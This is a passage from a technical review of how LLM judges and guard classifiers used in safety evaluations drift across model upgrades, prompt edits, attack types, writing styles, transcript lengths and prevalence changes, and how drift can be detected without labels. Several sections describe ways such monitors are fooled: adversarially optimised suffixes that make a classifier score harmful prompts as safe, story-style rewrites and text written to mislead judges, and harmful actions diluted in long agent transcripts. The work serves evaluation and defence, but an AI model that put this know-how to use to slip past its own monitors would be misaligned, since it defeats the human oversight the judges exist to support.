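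Even a better judge can also make new scores incomparable with old ones. Of the six open-weight judges, Gemma 4 agreed most closely with the human reviewers' soundness scores, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. Adopting it would have been sensible, but its scores would not have been comparable with Gemma 3's. Switching to another company's model usually disrupts the results even more. Across twelve pairs of judges from different companies, 40% to 77% of the items in the top 30% changed.

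### Do newer releases judge more accurately?

Yang and colleagues asked whether upgrades make judges more accurate. They tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. They compared each judge with the next larger or newer one on three datasets of answer pairs, using an exact McNemar test on the items for which both gave a readable verdict.

That made 18 tests, of which about one would be significant at the 5% level by chance. They therefore used Holm's correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/18, the next below 0.05/17, and so on until one fails. Only two results remained significant, both comparing the smallest Qwen3 model with the second smallest. On LLMBar, the benchmark of deliberately tricky pairs, accuracy rose from 46.3% with the smallest to 61.7% with the second smallest. No MiniMax release differed from the one before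 it by more than 2.2 points, and none of these differences was significant even before the correction. A safety team that tests a new judge on ten harm categories needs the same kind of correction.

Despite the MiniMax result, the releases may not be interchangeable. Accuracy can stay stable while many verdicts flip, if new errors replace old ones, as in the 200-anchor example. The best judge also differed on each of the three datasets, so a team should choose a replacement by testing candidates on its own labelled outputs rather than by reputation.

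Yang and colleagues also reversed the order of the two answers in each LLMBar pair, which should not affect which answer is better. The smallest Qwen3 judge changed 32.0% of its verdicts. The MiniMax releases changed between 11.7% and 14.7%, and the newest, M2.7, changed the most. A team that showed the answers to the old judge in one order and to the new judge in the opposite order could see about 15% of verdicts change even if the models were identical. Most safety judges grade one output at a time, but the order of the labels or examples in the prompt could have a similar effect, so it should be the same for both judges.

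Taking more votes adds little when a judge's errors are as correlated as those of Qwen3 and MiniMax. If the errors of K votes have a correlation of ρ, the votes carry about as much information as

K / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. At Qwen3's correlation of about 0.95, five votes are worth 1.04. At about 0.7, as for MiniMax, they are worth 1.3. Mixing judges from different families also helped less than independent errors would have.

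### Changes to the prompt and the parser

Editing the prompt can change a judge as much as replacing the model. The best evidence comes from *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Xinran Zhang, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded six models' replies to 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, using twelve prompts with the same definition of harm. Half the prompts told the judge to check each claim separately, and the other half asked for one overall assessment. Half of each group also gave the judge an expert persona, and each of the four combinations came in three wordings.

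DeepSeek V3's share of harmful replies ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt. Wording alone accounted for up to 20.1 percentage points. The least and most harmful of the six models almost always kept their ranks, but the order of those in between often changed. GLM-5 looked more harmful than Sonnet 4.6 under some prompts and less harmful under others.

The effect was concentrated in copyright requests, where the share of harmful verdicts varied by 39.6 points. In every other category it varied by at most 5.4 points, and for chemical and biological harms it varied by 4.3. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the benchmark, so they could account for about 10 of the 12 points by which the six-model average moved. Whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful is open to interpretation, so the wording has more influence there. The 4.3-point variation for chemical and biological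 harms is still large relative to their average rate of 5.5%.

Xinran Zhang's experiment shows that a team can't assume rewording the prompt is harmless just because the definition of harm stays the same. The experiment can't show which prompt was most accurate, because Zhang had no human labels.

*Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a 2026 workshop paper by Zhu, gives a more extreme but much smaller example. ChatGPT graded the same eight Gemini outputs with three versions of a judge prompt, and the average score out of 10 was 0 with the first version, 8 with the second and 10 with the third. The judge found that all eight outputs broke the required format under the first version and that none did under the later two, which probably explains much of the jump from 0 to 8. Zhu advises teams to treat a prompt edit as a migration, with a small trial and agreed conditions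 for reverting, and never to pool results from different versions of the judge's prompt.

Parser changes are easier to check because the team can run the old and new parsers on the same stored replies without calling the model again. The main danger is a default verdict for replies that the parser can't read. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful outputs, but the parser fails on 5% of its replies and records them as harmless. The measured true-positive rate is then 85.5%. Fixing the parser returns the rate to 90% and makes the target system appear to have become more harmful.

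Without stored replies, it can be hard to tell whether a judge's accuracy improved or its verdicts just became easier to parse, as an experiment by Yang and colleagues shows. They had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 points between the first round and the last. But the software recorded any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A, and it saved neither the raw replies nor the parser's failures. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fewer parsing errors in later rounds. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the result as evidence that debate works.

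*Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026) recommends similar logging after an audit of a robot-safety leaderboard whose original scoring program had a defect. The advice also applies to LLM judges, although the program was not one. The paper recommends recording the exact code and settings of each scoring version and keeping logs detailed enough to score old runs again under new rules. It also recommends automatically testing the scoring program after every change, using a robot that does nothing. The equivalent test for a safety judge would use a few blank replies and plain refusals, which should never count as harmful.

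A new model often needs a new prompt, so both change at once. The team can separate their effects by running all four combinations of old and new model with old and new prompt. With 200 anchors and five runs of each combination, this takes 4,000 calls. If the old model with the new prompt already produces most of the flips, the prompt's wording is the main cause.

### The shelf life of fine-tuned judges

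Some teams train their own judge on examples of correct grading. The judge's weights then stay fixed while the target systems keep improving. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by training judges on answers from weaker, mostly older models and testing them on answers from stronger, mostly newer ones. The study used three base models and three training methods. Each test item paired a correct and an incorrect answer to a mathematics problem, and the judge scored a point only if it picked the correct answer in both orders of presentation.

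All nine judges did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. This may be partly because a strong model's wrong answers are harder to spot. To allow for that, Singh and colleagues also trained judges on the stronger models' answers and compared both sets of judges on the same test. The updated judges did better in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so outdated training data was part of the problem. The answers came from models released between June 2024 and March 2025, so a judge can become outdated in less than a year.

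Retraining didn't reduce accuracy much on the weaker models' answers, where the updated judges scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the originals. Continuing to train the original judge on new answers, instead of starting again, also reduced its loss of accuracy on the stronger models' answers. Accuracy often fell more on questions that the judge had not seen in training, where it was up to 10.2 points lower than on questions it had seen.

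These results come from mathematics, and harmful outputs rarely have a single correct answer to check against. The results still give a safety team a reason to test a fine-tuned judge whenever it starts grading a new target system, even if the judge's files haven't changed. A retrained judge needs the same side-by-side comparison as any other replacement.

### Reporting a changed grader

Anthropic documented a change of this kind in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It had split its grader for long conversations about suicide and self-harm into separate graders for each subject, to better detect problems such as delayed referrals to crisis services. In the new results, Mythos Preview responded appropriately in 94% of conversations, compared with 76% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 64% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic warns that the figures for earlier models differ from those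 in previous cards because of evaluation updates.

Giving new figures for the earlier models was right, because comparing Mythos Preview's 94% with a number from an older card would mix two graders. Publishing both graders' verdicts on the same conversations would be even more useful. If the margins of error, which range from 7 to 14 points, are 95% intervals, there were probably only about 45 conversations per model. One changed verdict would then move a rate by about two points, so even a modest difference between graders could change the rates considerably.

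Changes in categories need the same kind of notice. In its results for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI says that it merged its "hate" and "harassment" evaluations and renamed "violence" as "gore", and that the second change affected only the name. Scores reported under the same benchmark name can also come from different judges. AIMS's *HarmBench*, a reference page hosted at Stanford, explains that the HELM Safety leaderboard grades HarmBench replies with its own safety classifier instead of the benchmark's original one. HELM Safety also leaves out the original attack methods, so the two sets of scores differ in more than the judge.

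The team should write down its rules for switching judges beforehand. *SURE* (Han, Jung and Lee) proposes a procedure for updates to target systems that compares paired results on a frozen set of tests and ends in a decision to release, block or escalate. The procedure adapts easily to judges. A team could release the new judge if its flips stay within the noise floor and neither error rate gets clearly worse, block it if either error rate does, and escalate any other case.

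Escalation can require little labelling. Suppose both judges grade 2,000 recent outputs and disagree on 5% of them, as SpeechMap's judges did. People need to label only those 100 outputs to find out which judge made more mistakes on the sample, because the judges are either both right or both wrong on the rest. These labels won't reveal harmful outputs that both judges missed, so the team still needs to label a separate random sample to estimate the new judge's error rates.

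## How new kinds of input degrade a judge

A judge's error rates are averages over the outputs it grades. Some outputs are harder to grade, so the rates can change with the mix of outputs even if the judge's model, prompt and parser stay the same. In a long evaluation, the mix changes with new attacks, target systems and languages, and with longer transcripts from AI agents.

### New attacks and target models

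*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested safety judges on this kind of variety. It used five attack methods to get harmful replies from four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The attacks ranged from making the harmful request directly to best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts with small random changes to the wording. People labelled 6,642 of the replies on a five-point scale, with 3 or above counting as harmful. The study then compared four judges' verdicts with these labels.

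The study's main test used a balanced dataset in which half the replies for each attack and model were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Many of the judges' results were close to that. On replies to plain harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time when Llama 3.1 8B wrote the reply and 58% when Gemma 27B did.

Moving the cutoff between harmful and harmless wouldn't have helped much. AUROC is the chance that a judge scores a random harmful reply above a random harmless one, and guessing would give 0.5. In the study, a judge called JailJudge had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 when grading Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the attack.

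The attack that was hardest to judge varied by target model, so a team has to check its judge on the combinations of attack and target it uses. WildGuard's calibration error likewise had to be measured separately for each model that wrote the responses.

These results come from an unusually hard sample. People labelled only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged, because labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up the budget. Only 1,437 of the 6,642 replies, or 22%, were harmful (the paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies). StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged the other 5,205, and other judges are more likely to misclassify such replies too.

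This selection alone can make a good judge look poor. Suppose two judges each have a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If 10% of ordinary traffic is harmful, each judge is right 94.5% of the time. Suppose also that the second judge repeats 60% of the first judge's false alarms and catches 95% of the harmful outputs that the first one caught. On a sample of outputs that the first judge flagged, half of them harmful and half benign, the second judge's accuracy is 67.5%.

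The sample also contains none of the harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed, so it is of little use for estimating how much harm judges miss. Different definitions of harm may explain some of the errors. The labellers counted a reply as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its content was wrong or it gave only partial help with many caveats. A judge with a narrower definition would score lower on accuracy even if it read every reply correctly.

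The coin-flip result is therefore a poor estimate of a judge's accuracy on ordinary traffic. It is more relevant to a team that uses one judge to check another's flags, because the second judge would receive the same kind of sample.

Judges have done much better on samples chosen without regard to a judge's verdict. On Meguimtsop and colleagues' stratified sample, GPT-5.5 reached a kappa of 0.857 against the human consensus and Claude Opus 4.7 0.868, close to the labellers' agreement with each other. The choice of judge also made little difference to how each company's models scored. GPT-5.5 labelled OpenAI's responses as refusals only about one percentage point more often than Claude Opus 4.7 did.

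However, these judges were newer general-purpose models, their task was mainly to recognise refusals, and nobody had optimised the requests against a target. It is hard to tell how much of the difference between the two studies comes from better judges and how much from easier material.

### How false positives change the ranking of attacks

An attack's success rate is usually the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt produces a harmful reply. When a judge decides what is harmful, each attempt is another chance for a false alarm. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, a completely safe target would appear to fail on 1% of requests after ten attempts each, 63% after 1,000, and nearly all after 10,000. A red team that increases its number of attempts can therefore make a stable target look much less safe.

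*A Coin Flip for Safety* adjusts for false alarms by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful. In the paper's main example, best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. If, hypothetically, best-of-N succeeded on 90% of requests with a precision of 15%, and another attack succeeded on 50% with a precision of 40%, the corrected rates would be 13.5% and 20%, and the other attack would rank higher.

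The new ranking is only approximate because multiplying by precision can lower a success rate but never raise it. A full correction would also add the harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed. Without that, an attack with many such replies would look weaker than it is.

The correction also treats each success as if it had only one flagged reply. At a precision of 22%, one flagged reply has a 22% chance of being harmful. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is harmful rises to 71% with five flagged replies and 92% with ten. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

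### More capable target systems

A judge may find a stronger system's failures harder to recognise. The best evidence comes from coding, where a judge's verdict can be compared with the results of running the program's tests. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared 35 versions of a coding agent on the same 250 software issues. Three judges, kept the same throughout, read each issue and the agent's proposed fix, then decided whether the fix worked. Accepting a fix that failed its tests is the same kind of error as missing a harmful output in a safety evaluation.

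| Judge | Failed fixes accepted, median agent | Range across agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% |

The judges accepted more failed fixes from the more capable agents, even when Li compared agents on the same issues. The correlation between capability and false acceptance averaged 0.82, and it was 0.94 in a follow-up with eight configurations of a different agent framework on the same issues.

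This can exaggerate progress. After one upgrade, the share of issues the agent solved fell by 0.4 percentage points according to the tests, but two of the judges reported gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points. Across 60 comparisons between an older and a newer version, the judges reported eight improvements that the tests couldn't confirm. They never confidently called a real improvement a decline, and their overall ranking of the 35 agents was still fairly close to the tests' ranking.

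When Li used error rates measured on the old version to correct the new version's score, the comparison's average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

The results have two limits. Tests sometimes reject correct work, and if this happens more often to strong agents, some of the judgments counted as mistakes were correct. The study also didn't involve harmful outputs. If the pattern carries over to safety, a judge would miss more harm as the target system became more capable, and the evaluation would overstate the system's safety.

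### Writing style

A new target system may write in a different style from the old one. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of style with 100 replies, half of them harmful. Another model rewrote each reply as bullet points, as news and as a story. People then labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and their labels matched the originals for at least 99% of the replies in every style. Any change in a judge's error rates that is too large for the few mismatches to explain must therefore come from the judge's response to the style.

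Bullet points made almost no difference, but stories did:

| Judge | False-negative rate, original → story | False-positive rate, original → story |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% |

With only 50 harmful replies, each one counts for two percentage points. The HarmBench classifier missed 12 more harmful replies and ShieldGemma missed 10 more, which is probably too many to be chance. WildGuard missed five more, which could be chance. Even if all its changes were in the same direction, an exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.06.

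If 10% of outputs were harmful, the HarmBench classifier would flag 28.6% of outputs in the original style and 19.0% of the same outputs written as stories. A target system that shifted to a more narrative style would therefore appear a third less harmful, while the judge would miss three times as many harmful outputs.

Eiras and colleagues also found that text written to mislead judges could make some of them classify every harmful output as safe, which makes deliberate deception a more serious threat than style.

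### Harm types and languages

A change in the mix of harm types has a similar effect, because some harms are harder to judge than others. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges' accuracy varied widely among the 100 harmful requests. Keeping only the 41 requests the judges handled best raised average accuracy from 57% to 70%. Part of this gain is probably luck, because the study chose the requests and measured the improvement on the same labels. Dropping the difficult requests also leaves a benchmark that mainly covers harms judges already recognise. It is better to keep the difficult requests and report their error rates separately.

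There is less evidence about languages. *IndicSafe* (2026) used GPT-4o to sort over 60,000 replies in 12 Indic languages into safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous. Bilingual people checked a 5% sample and agreed moderately with the judge (kappa of about 0.64). This figure combines all the languages, so it could hide poor judging in one of them. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists other studies that pool languages, and one that relied on agreement figures from English.

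Translating replies into English first doesn't remove the problem. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) kept a GPT-4o judge and its instructions fixed but gave it machine translations instead of the original replies. The share judged harmful rose from 49.3% to 58.7% in one comparison and from 48.7% to 51.3% in another. The translations may have changed the meaning, so it isn't clear which verdicts were better. Still, adding a translation step mid-evaluation could change the share judged harmful by about nine points.

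*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) has a good design to follow. Human annotators checked an LLM judge's verdicts in ten languages and five harm categories, and the rate of discrepancies was one of the main measures. Doing this precisely is expensive. With about 100 harmful items per language and three labels per item, ten languages would take about 3,000 labels, not counting harmless items.

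### Longer transcripts

If the target system is an agent, the judge may have to read a transcript of dozens of actions and tool results instead of one reply. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges that graded whether web agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of transcripts but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Ameur and colleagues didn't rerun the analysis and don't claim that length caused the drop, since long runs may also involve harder tasks.

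*LongGuard* (2026) provides more controlled evidence about safety. It placed unsafe content in growing amounts of harmless filler and measured how often guard models still caught it. The table gives the average true-positive rate of six guards:

| Filler | 250 tokens | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | 69% | 59% | 44% | 30% | 27% |
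| Code | 84% | 77% | 66% | 57% | 49% |
| Chinese text | 72% | 64% | 51% | 44% | 39% |

*LongGuard* attributes the decline to dilution, in which unsafe content makes up a smaller proportion of the text, rather than to the text's absolute length. This is worrying for agent evaluations, where a single harmful action can be surrounded by hours of ordinary work.

In a related failure, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026, *Aligning Agents via Planning*) found that judges choosing the better of two agent transcripts often failed to penalise a safety violation at the end of a long series of harmless turns. Accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens, but above 32,000 several judges did worse than guessing. But the benchmark has only 51 safety pairs, and their longest transcripts are about 11,000 tokens each, so the drop above 32,000 must come from other kinds of task. In *StepShield* (2026), an LLM judge's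 score for detecting rogue agents early fell from 0.71 on runs of 3–8 steps to 0.47 on runs of 15–20.

Longer transcripts are sometimes easier to judge. *ObjexMT* (2025) asked models to name the hidden objective of a jailbreak spread over several turns, and average accuracy rose from 33% on the shortest quarter of conversations to 81% on the longest. But the cutoff for the longest quarter was only 4,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 tokens. At that length, more turns probably add more evidence than clutter.

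A gradual change in transcript length can look like a change in safety. Suppose a judge catches 85% of short harmful transcripts and 45% of long ones. If the share of harmful transcripts that are long rises from 20% to 60%, the judge's overall true-positive rate falls from 77% to 61%. Its results on an anchor set of only short transcripts would not change. Anchors should cover the full range of lengths, and the team should log the length of each transcript the judge grades.

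A judge's design can greatly affect how well it detects an agent's faults. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in correct runs of a simulated customer-support agent. A judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with the four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often because its input was identical. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. A team that moves from testing a chatbot to testing an agent needs a judge that reads more than the final reply, and it should measure false alarms on clean runs alongside detection.

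A judge can also do well on long, realistic runs. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of their assignment, had an expert label 100 runs, half of which the judge had flagged. The judge caught all 36 runs with violations and wrongly flagged 14 others. Unlike the audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, this one included runs that the judge had passed, so it could have found missed violations. It found none in 50 such runs, which is encouraging, although as many as 7% of the runs the judge passes could still contain violations.

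Splitting a long transcript into segments can counter dilution, but it increases false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless segments and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one segment in 64% of harmless transcripts with 20 segments. A judge that scores segments therefore needs a much lower false-positive rate per segment and a new baseline.

### When harm becomes rarer

Even if a judge's error rates stay constant, the meaning of its verdicts depends on prevalence. The share of positive verdicts that are right is

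precision = (true-positive rate × prevalence) / flagged share

The table applies this to 10,000 outputs graded by the judge from the earlier examples, with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%:

| Prevalence | Harmful outputs | Caught | False alarms | Positive verdicts that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
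| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% |

A judge that scores very well on a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs can therefore produce mostly false alarms on a real product. If the target system becomes safer and the share of harmful outputs falls from 10% to 1%, the judge's false-positive rate has to drop from 5% to about 0.45% to keep 67% of its positive verdicts correct.

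The arithmetic may be too optimistic. The harm that remains after a target system improves is likely to be subtler, so the judge's true-positive rate may fall along with the prevalence of harm.

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, ran into this problem with the 21 LLM judges described in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026). Each judge looks for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis or making a factual error. Over six months, the judges flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model failed to confirm 94% of them. The second model could be wrong too, but the flags were clearly hard to reproduce. One judge also drifted after a vendor upgraded its model, and the share of outputs that passed the factual-accuracy check fell from 97% to 11% in a day.

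To measure precision, the team ran all 21 judges on 2,482 synthetic cases and found that only 24 of the 4,002 flags, or 0.6%, were right. The judges had given about 52,000 verdicts, so their average false-positive rate was about 7.6%, while only about one verdict in 2,200 was a confirmed failure. With failures that rare, even a judge that caught every one and had a 5% false-positive rate would be right in only about 1% of its flags.

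MagicSchool then made three changes. It chose a model for each judge separately, rewrote the instructions to reserve a "fail" for clear and serious problems, and had many of the judges grade each case up to five times, raising a flag only if every run failed it. Flags dropped to 88, of which 43 were right, so precision rose to 49%. The false-positive rate fell to about 0.09%, making false alarms roughly as rare as confirmed failures, which now made up about one verdict in 1,200.

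The size of the improvement is uncertain. Rohlfs and colleagues tuned the judges on the same cases they used to measure the result. They also checked the first set of flags partly with fixed rules, but the second set entirely by hand.

Requiring every run to agree can also hide real harm. If a judge catches 90% of harmful outputs on each run and its errors are independent, three unanimous runs catch only 73%. The loss is smaller when the judge repeats its errors, as many do. To guard against this loss, MagicSchool tested the judges on 570 deliberately obvious failures, and they caught all of them. That test can't show whether the rule hid borderline failures. Rohlfs and colleagues also warn that the unanimous rule would be wrong for live moderation.

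The gain in precision also depends on the failure rate. If MagicSchool's products improved until failures were ten times rarer, the same judges would raise about four correct flags for every 45 false ones, and precision would fall from 49% to about 9%.

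## What can be detected without new human labels

A judge may grade hundreds of thousands of outputs in a month while people label only a few hundred. Engineers who run other machine-learning systems are also short of labels, so they look for differences between new and old data. This takes little effort and can show a team where to look for problems, but not how many mistakes the judge is making.

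### Inputs, prevalence and correct labels

Research on drift distinguishes three kinds of change in the data that a model receives:

| What changes | Example | Sign in unlabelled data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mix of inputs (covariate shift) | The target system answers more medical questions | The texts differ, and often the scores too |
| Prevalence (label shift) | Harmful replies become rarer but look the same as before | The flagged share moves |
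| Correct label for a given input (concept drift) | A new policy counts advice on drug doses as harmful | None |

Even a clear change in the flagged share is ambiguous. Suppose the judge from the earlier examples, with a true-positive rate of 90%, a false-positive rate of 5% and a prevalence of 10%, goes from flagging 13.5% of outputs to flagging 22%. If only prevalence has changed, both error rates still hold and 20% of outputs are now harmful. If only the mix of inputs has changed, so that flagged and unflagged outputs are each as likely to be harmful as before, 15.6% of outputs are now harmful. The unlabelled verdicts are identical in both cases, but the judge makes mistakes on 6.0% of outputs in the first case and 8.2% in the second.

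*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method can work out a classifier's accuracy under every kind of shift without labels from the new data. Without those labels, a team can work out the accuracy only if its assumptions about the shift already determine how likely each label is for each input.

### Three ways to compare old and new data

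The population stability index comes from banking, where lenders use it to check whether current customers resemble the ones on whom they built a credit model. For a judge, the team sorts scores into bands and compares each band's share of the outputs in the two periods:

index = sum over bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

| Score band | Old share | New share | Contribution |
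| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 70% | 60% | −0.10 × −0.154 = 0.015 |
| Middle | 20% | 25% | 0.05 × 0.223 = 0.011 |
| High | 10% | 15% | 0.05 × 0.405 = 0.020 |

The total is about 0.047. By convention, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, and 0.25 or more means a large change. Yet the share of outputs in the highest band, where most of the harm should be, has grown by half.

In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues point out that these levels ignore both the sample size and the number of bands. With three bands and 1,000 outputs in each period, chance alone pushes the index above about 0.012 one time in twenty, so 0.047 is strong evidence of a change. With 100 outputs in each period, that figure rises to about 0.12, and chance could easily explain 0.047. With ten bands and 100 outputs in each period,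 an unchanged judge would average about 0.18 and usually set off the alert. The index also becomes infinite if a band is empty in one period, which can easily happen to the top band when harm is rare. A team should set its own alert level by drawing many random samples from the old shares and calculating the index for each.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test doesn't require grouping scores into bands. At each possible score, it compares the share of old outputs at or below that score with the share of new ones, then uses the largest gap. In the banded example, 70% of old outputs and 60% of new ones are in the low band, so the gap is 0.10. With 1,000 outputs in each period, a gap above about 0.06 occurs by chance one time in twenty, so the 0.10 gap triggers an alarm under the KS test but not under the customary index level.

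The KS test is too sensitive in very large samples. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a customer base of 100,000 in which the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. The test rejects "no change" with a p-value of 0.15%, although hardly anyone would care about the difference. A team that grades 100,000 outputs a month should look at the size of the difference as well as the p-value.

Neither method helps if the texts change but the scores don't. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the texts themselves through their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text's content. Texts with similar content get similar embeddings. The calculation uses the average similarity between pairs of texts:

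MMD² = similarity within old texts + similarity within new texts − 2 × similarity between old and new

If the average similarity is 0.50 among the old texts, 0.54 among the new texts, and 0.46 between old and new texts, the result is 0.50 + 0.54 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.12. Two samples from the same source would give roughly zero. Shuffling the texts between the two periods gives a p-value, as in the test for log-probabilities. The embedding model has to stay fixed, or an update to it will look like a change in the texts.

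### How well the tests work

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, ran the standard comparison of these methods on image classifiers. They simulated ten kinds of shift, such as noise, rotation and the removal of images from one class, and recorded how often each method noticed. KS tests on the classifier's own output probabilities did best overall. With 1,000 new images they detected 70% of the shifts, compared with 61% for the best version of MMD. The table gives the detection rate for these KS tests:

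| Simulated shift | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All shifts | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Shifts that affect 10% of the images | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| Removal of images from one class | 7% | 40% | 70% |

The last row shows a change in prevalence alone. Some of these removals took out the whole class, about a tenth of the data, and the tests still had difficulty detecting the change. A fall in harmful outputs from 2% to 1% would be far harder to detect.

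The tests also found real differences that didn't matter. They flagged the standard split of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. In another dataset, the training images showed objects from one side and the test images from the other. The tests detected this difference, but the classifier did just as well on both sets.

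*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) applied the KS test to four safety classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. In each of 800 runs, a classifier scored 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the earliest scores in that run. It raised an alarm in every run, and in 87% of runs the alarm came after the change and there was no alarm on an unchanged control stream. With the 100-score window, the average delay was about 40 prompts.

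These numbers come from streams that switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so a classifier that made no mistakes would have set off the same alarms. Leong acknowledges this and says the result shows that a change in scores was detected, not a loss of accuracy.

A smaller experiment came closer to the failure that safety teams fear. Leong collected 22 harmful prompts with suffixes that attackers' software had optimised until one of the classifiers, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, scored them as safe. Score monitors are weakest against harmful prompts that look like ordinary harmless traffic. Most of the successful attacks looked like this, so monitoring DeBERTa's scores failed to reveal the attack in 38 of 40 runs.

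MMD on the classifiers' embeddings detected the change in all 120 runs in which Leong tried it, but the shifts in these runs were again large and sudden. Its false-alarm rate for Llama Guard was 10%, based on only 30 samples.

Variety in harmless prompts can also set off the KS test. When Leong replaced a uniform stream of harmless prompts with a mixture of chat, code, creative writing and longer conversations, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a sample of the mixed traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%. The old data in such comparisons should therefore cover the full range of normal traffic, including weekends, product launches and school holidays if these affect what users ask. Checking the result every day causes further false alarms unless the team uses a test designed for repeated checks.

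### Estimating accuracy from the judge's own confidence

A judge's average confidence is a reliable estimate of its accuracy only if the judge is still calibrated, so an average confidence of 88% does not by itself show 88% accuracy.

Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC). The team sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old, labelled verdicts below it equals the judge's error rate on them. For example, if the judge was wrong on 10% of the labelled outputs, and 10% of its verdicts on them had a confidence below 0.82, the threshold is 0.82. If 14% of new verdicts fall below that threshold, the judge's estimated accuracy on them is 86%. On image and text benchmarks, ATC's estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods.

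ATC doesn't require the judge to be calibrated at the start, but it requires the relationship between confidence and accuracy to stay the same. Calibration drift is a change in that relationship, so using ATC to check for it is circular. If a team added Hsiao's warning about overconfidence to its prompt, more verdicts would probably fall below the threshold and ATC's accuracy estimate would fall, although Hsiao found that accuracy barely changed. If a judge became more confident without becoming more accurate, the estimate would rise.

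An accuracy estimate based on a classifier's average confidence can be far too high. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a simple toxicity classifier on the embeddings of online comments, then disturbed the embeddings to imitate an update of the language model that produced them. The classifier's accuracy fell to 51.7%, about the same as guessing, while its average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%. The estimate would have been 21 percentage points too high.

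The experiment is weaker evidence of how easily a classifier breaks. Sahoo and colleagues describe the disturbance as a rotation of about 1°, but their own formula for random noise gives about 31°, because 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions adds up to about 60% of the embedding's length. They also say real model updates may behave differently.

A change in the judge's average confidence is worth investigating, since something must have caused it, but steady confidence is poor evidence that the judge still works.

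### Agreement among several judges

Running two or three other judges on the same outputs gives a team another signal. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measures their agreement with a concordance score. If a share p of the judges calls an output harmful, the score is

concordance = 1 + p × log₂(p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.19 and an even split scores 0. (A term with a share of zero counts as zero.)

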